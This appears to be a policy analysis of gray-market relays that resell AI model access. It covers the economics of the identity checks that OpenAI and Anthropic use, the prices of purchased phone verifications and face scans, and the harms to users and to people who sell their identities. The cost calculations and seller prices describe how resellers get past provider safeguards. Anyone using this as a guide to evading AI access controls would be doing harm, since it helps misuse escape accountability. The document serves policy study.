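Huxiu sees the rule mainly as a way for OpenAI to protect its revenue and gain lasting control over intermediaries. It compares the rule to an emperor offering bandits a pardon and a post in his army instead of wiping them out. In its view, OpenAI could easily shut down the relays but finds them useful. They reach customers whom OpenAI can't easily serve, and who would switch to Claude, Gemini or a Chinese model if their relay lost access to GPT. They take on small, risky customers, and the new rule makes them bear part of the cost of monitoring those customers. They can also help OpenAI detect companies trying to copy its models, a practice that the updated policy restricts more explicitly.

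Huxiu acknowledges that some of this is speculation. The claim that OpenAI could easily shut down the relays is also doubtful, because the relays have quickly replaced accounts that Anthropic closed. If a provider can't eliminate intermediaries, bringing the more responsible ones under common rules is a sensible safety policy, even if it also makes money.

The concern about competition is harder to dismiss. Huxiu reports that a leading aggregator charges official prices plus a 5.5% fee on deposits. A gateway charging that fee earns $55,000 on $1 million of annual deposits, which may not pay for one person to investigate misuse. On $1 billion, it earns $55 million and can afford a department. Imposing the same duties on every gateway can therefore protect large ones from small rivals. Approved gateways would also depend on OpenAI to keep approving them, even though many also sell its competitors'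 models.

How OpenAI makes its decisions will show a good deal about which purpose dominates. According to Huxiu, the company promised to base enforcement on documented conduct and risk, to be consistent and proportionate, and to reconsider a restriction if an intermediary's behaviour or safeguards improve enough. It gave no details of how this would work. Published criteria would let a rejected gateway see whether its safeguards had fallen short, and would make it harder for OpenAI to refuse a gateway for selling too much of a rival's model. They would also help a small company see what to fix before applying again. Without that information, it may drop OpenAI's models or keep selling them as an unapproved relay.

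## What do identity checks change?

A provider gains little from blocking a customer who can return under another name for a few cents. Identity checks make a new name more expensive, but they also burden honest customers, and blocked customers sometimes return under the names of real people who sold their identities.

### What each check establishes

The simplest check is a code sent to a phone. It shows little more than that whoever opened the account could briefly read messages sent to that number. It can still serve as a rough quota on accounts. Google's *Verify your account*, for example, mentions a limit on how many accounts can be created with each number. A payment card with a matching billing address is stronger evidence of identity because a bank has usually identified the cardholder, but the cardholder may not be the person using the model.

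OpenAI began asking organisations for government ID in April 2025 for access to its more advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes two checks, and a customer may need either or both before using certain products or models. In the business check, OpenAI may compare an organisation's details with official registration or tax records. In the identity check, a person presents a physical ID from a supported country and sometimes takes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. Customers who fail keep the access they already had, so this check protects only particular models and features. OpenAI also occasionally asks users for ID to confirm that they are eligible to use its services at all, and *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out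 exceptions.

Since April 2026, Anthropic has asked selected users for a photo ID, often with a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists broad triggers: access to certain capabilities, routine "platform integrity checks", and other safety or compliance measures. EconoTimes adds that a check can follow unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported region. Organisations may also have to give a legal name, address and registration number.

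In June 2026, Anthropic updated its privacy policy to cover identity checks. A spokesperson said the checks applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave those users a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The new policy covered the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business subscriptions, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026).

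Someone who passes an identity check has shown that they had a genuine-looking document that day and resembled its photo, but not where they live, what they plan to do or who will use the account later.

### The cost per person

For a reseller, a check is one more expense. Suppose an identity good enough to pass costs F dollars, lasts L weeks before the provider closes the account, and serves N people. The check then adds

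F/(NL)

dollars per person per week. If F is $30, L is 2 and N is 10, that is $1.50. If only one person uses the identity, it is $15.

Doubling F has the same effect as halving N or L. But a provider can usually change N and L by much more than it can change F:

| Change | F | N | L | Cost per person per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $30 | 10 | 2 weeks | $1.50 |
| Stricter check doubles the price of an identity | $60 | 10 | 2 weeks | $3.00 |
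| Usage cap leaves room for two people | $30 | 2 | 2 weeks | $7.50 |
| Provider closes the account after two days | $30 | 10 | 2 days | $10.50 |
| Usage cap and faster closure together | $30 | 2 | 2 days | $52.50 |

A stricter check may not double F. Once a check reliably rejects forgeries, resellers have to pay real people to take it, and the price depends mainly on the least those people will accept. A more demanding selfie doesn't change that amount much. The provider controls the usage cap directly, but a low cap also restricts honest heavy users. The provider could limit that harm by starting new accounts with a low cap and raising it as they build a record of ordinary use.

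A cap limits total usage rather than the number of people, so N depends on how much each person uses. If an account can draw $500 worth of usage a week at metered prices, a $30 identity that lasts two weeks adds 3 cents to the cost of each dollar of usage (30 ÷ 1,000). With a cap of $100 a week, it adds 15 cents, which is more than the 14 cents that relays usually charge. A relay could hardly absorb that increase. Like other price increases, though, it would do little to deter a person who needs one dangerous answer.

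Sharing can also shorten an account's life, because ten strangers on one account look less like a normal customer than two do. Suppose an identity lasts 20/N weeks when N people share it. One person then gets twenty weeks from it and ten people get two, and the cost is $1.50 per person per week in both cases. If the provider's detection makes the lifetime fall faster than this as N grows, sharing raises each person's weekly cost.

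The formula applies only if every account has to pass the check. When a provider checks only the accounts it has flagged, a relay can abandon a flagged account and open another. If a new, unchecked account costs $2, no relay will pay $30 to get the old one through the check unless the old account has a lot of prepaid usage left. The check then costs the relay about as much as a ban would. This may help explain why the cheapest relays were still selling access at discounts of more than 90% in June 2026, two months after Anthropic introduced its check.

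TechNode's *Claude puts up a wall as ID checks complicate access* (2026) suggested that older accounts might become valuable. They would be valuable if Anthropic mostly checked new accounts, but some of the users who reported ID prompts in November had been paying for a year or longer.

### What identities sell for

Phone verification is cheap to buy. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced a University of Cambridge index that tracks what sellers charge for the text-message code needed to open a fake account. It covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, according to the university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The Cambridge researchers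 attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and photo-ID rules. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's leaders, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in *The Jerusalem Post*.

The Japanese price is about 49 times the British one, and arbitrage doesn't close the gap because the two products aren't interchangeable for every buyer. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so anyone who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. Before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, probably because of demand from influence campaigns. The researchers found no such link on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country works as well in another. Buyers there can choose the cheapest country, so Japan's strict rules give Facebook almost no protection.

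An AI provider that accepts phone numbers from both Japan and the United Kingdom is in much the same position as Facebook. Getting past its phone check costs closer to 10 cents than to $4.93, even though the price gap between the countries remains. The cheapest accepted country determines how strong this safeguard is. The provider can strengthen it somewhat by requiring the phone number, card and billing address to match, since a reseller then needs a consistent set.

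Sellers also spread the cost of a SIM card across many platforms. If a $10 card opens accounts on 200 of them, the card costs 5 cents per account, and doubling its price adds only another 5 cents. But advertised prices don't include the cost of failed attempts. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large seller and more than 90% with another. At 26 cents an attempt, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first seller and at most 29 cents from the second.

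For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues bought 4,695 Google accounts with verified phone numbers. The going price was $85 to $500 per thousand, or about 9 to 50 cents each, 10 to 100 times the price of accounts without this check. Google disabled 68% of the first 2,217 within a month. If it closed accounts at a steady rate, the average one lasted about 26 days. A 50-cent account shared by ten people would then have cost each of them a little over a cent a week.

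The same study shows that a provider can change F. During the study, prices fell by 30–40% as sellers exploited cheap sources of phone numbers, then recovered after Google penalised the phone carriers that fake accounts used most. Google thus raised the price of a fake account without asking most honest customers for anything more. When the researchers bought another batch of accounts a few months later, the sellers had largely switched to other carriers, so Google would have had to keep watching for new sources.

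There is much less evidence on the price of passing a photo-ID check. Qian points to Worldcoin, a project that scans irises to limit each person to one account. Sellers offered iris scans taken from people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. That is roughly 300 times the price of a British phone verification, so a check of this kind could be a much bigger obstacle.

However, this is a single price from a different system. Anthropic's check requires both a government document and a face, which could make a usable identity more expensive, while competition among sellers could make it cheaper. Qian's account of how brokers recruit people for such checks is also based on informal conversations and desk research. None of this shows how long a purchased identity lasts or how many people share it, so the $1.50 above is an illustration, not an estimate.

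### Do checks only create a trade in evasion?

Qian argues that every control has produced a business that defeats it. China's internet censorship created a thriving trade in tools for getting around it, and phone, card and selfie checks have created similar trades in numbers, cards and identities. Qian also worries that a terrorist could use the same routes as programmers. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* warns that restrictions on models can miss determined people while hurting legitimate developers and researchers.

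The usual reply is that a check can be useful without stopping everyone. Qian accepts that blocking raises the cost of access, and a higher cost makes some people give up. The Cambridge researchers think expensive SIM cards probably suppress malicious activity, although their index measures prices rather than misuse. Osawa reported in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that the new check endangered access for Chinese businesses that had been getting around Anthropic's restrictions. These customers were motivated and already knew some workarounds, so the check seems to have been an obstacle, at least at first.

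How many people an identity check deters depends on how developed the trade in evading it is. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if it were free, and the most they would pay for a week's access is spread evenly between $0 and $50. If each needs their own identity at $15 a week, 300 drop out. If a relay lets them share identities for $1.50 each a week, only 30 do. The trade removes most of the check's effect on price, though having to find and trust a seller will still put some people off. Those who remain have, on average, more to gain from misuse than those who drop out.

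Checks can also make bans last by making banned accounts more expensive to replace. If each account gives someone a 27% chance of success before it is closed, as in the earlier example, they would need an average of about 3.7 accounts to succeed once. Those accounts cost about 37 cents in total if each needs only a British phone verification, and about $111 if each needs a $30 identity. A relay customer avoids most of this expense, because the relay spreads the cost of replacing accounts over all its customers.

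Attribution is the benefit of identity checks that is hardest to get around by paying someone. A person who has shown their own passport knows that the provider could give their name to the police. This should deter most casual misuse, though nobody seems to have measured how much. If the user bought an identity from a broker, the name leads to the person who sold it to the broker. The police might learn something about the broker from that person, but they still wouldn't know who sent the request.

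### Who pays for the checks?

The most obvious drawback of identity checks is that users lose privacy. Under Anthropic's policy, a flagged user may have to provide a scan of a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry. In *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, Constantin (2026) treats this as biometric data, which is especially sensitive because people can't replace their face if the data is stolen. An outside company, Persona, holds the images. Anthropic says that it can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them or train models on them. It may still have to hand them over in response to a valid legal demand. SC Media reports that users have also criticised how long Persona keeps data.

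An honest person who wants to discuss an illness or a political view may therefore prefer to use a relay. This lets them avoid showing their passport, but the relay can read everything they ask.

Some customers submit to identity checks and lose access anyway. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, whose account Anthropic closed immediately after he uploaded his passport. The company had charged him for a subscription two days earlier. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia reported similar closures. New Zealand is a supported country, and Anthropic's list of supported regions doesn't mention citizenship.

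These complaints don't prove that Anthropic bans people for having a Russian passport. The company hadn't commented, a letter to the user in Georgia mentioned "a large number of signals" without naming them, and some people with Chinese passports passed. But Anthropic's rule is about where people live, and a passport is poor evidence of that. It can wrongly count against a Russian living in Auckland and fail to identify a Canadian living in Moscow. A residence permit would be better evidence, and OpenAI accepts one. According to Meduza, those banned included Russians abroad who had no residence permit in another country.

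Users who pass an identity check may still lose access later. One user told EconoTimes that they were approved on 31 October and reviewed again on 12 November, and that their account was then closed.

Mistakes can be hard to correct. OpenAI says nobody can manually override a verification result, and it gives no further details about individual decisions. On its developer forum, a user called ryanlldridge described failing verification after submitting a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical ID, and then being unable to try again. Another customer wrote in *[Help] “Organization could not be verified”* that a passport, a driving licence and a national ID had all failed. Forum posts come mostly from people with problems, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

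The people whose identities are for sale may be harmed the most. Qian warns that someone can later use a face collected for an AI company's check to open fraudulent bank accounts, leaving its owner with legal trouble and a damaged reputation. The broker's share also comes out of the $30, so the person may receive only a few dollars. If they later want to verify their own business with OpenAI, they may have already used up their one verification.

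Measures that make resale more expensive can make this harm worse. If each identity serves ten customers for two weeks, a relay with 10,000 customers needs 1,000 new identities every two weeks, or 500 a week. If a usage cap ends the sharing, the same customers need 5,000 a week. The number of people drawn into the trade then falls only if more than 90% of customers leave when their weekly cost rises from $1.50 to $15 each. Many programmers might leave, since they could use a Chinese model, but a provider can't assume that nine out of ten customers will.

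### Small tiers and mass access

Checks are more promising for vetted access, partly because there are few people to check. In April 2026, OpenAI planned to open its more permissive cyber tools to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By contrast, Anthropic has described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If a careful review takes two hours, reviewing 5,000 applicants would take about six employees a year, while reviewing 200 million users would take more than 200,000. If the checks wrongly fail 1% of honest people, there would be at most 50 cases to sort out by hand in the small tier, compared with two million in the large one.

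The US order against foreign users ended up shutting down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Before the government lifted most of the restrictions, it let US organisations it considered trustworthy use Mythos again, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Anthropic could enforce a short list of organisations, but nationality controls on a mass service would mean checking far more passports.

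A small tier also allows a provider to ask about more than identity. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* describes three levels of vetted access to its newer models. Applicants describe their security work and attest to the security controls their level requires. People who apply as individuals can get only one level, Defense access. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says that approval depends on trust, risk and intended use as well as identity. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to the rules for banks, which must identify each customer, learn what that customer normally does and watch the riskier ones more closely. A provider that knows an applicant tests hospital networks can much more easily notice when the account is used for something else, such as writing romance scams.

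Approved users also have more to lose. Suppose a security tester earns $100,000 a year from work that depends on vetted access and thinks lending out the account carries a 5% chance of losing a year's income. The tester would want at least $5,000 to take that risk. Ten people sharing the account for two weeks would each pay $250 a week, whereas sharing the $30 identity the same way would cost each of them $1.50 a week. Someone who sells a face scan and never intended to use the model doesn't risk losing income that depends on access.

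This advantage is weaker when the approved customer is an organisation. A bank's account may legitimately serve several hundred employees, so an unauthorised user is hard to spot, and an employee who shares access risks less than an independent tester would. The outsiders who gained access to Mythos Preview reportedly included a contractor and got in through a vendor's systems. For some products, OpenAI reduces this weakness by requiring an organisation to assign access to approved users, but it then depends on the organisation to keep its list accurate and to notice when an approved user shares their login.
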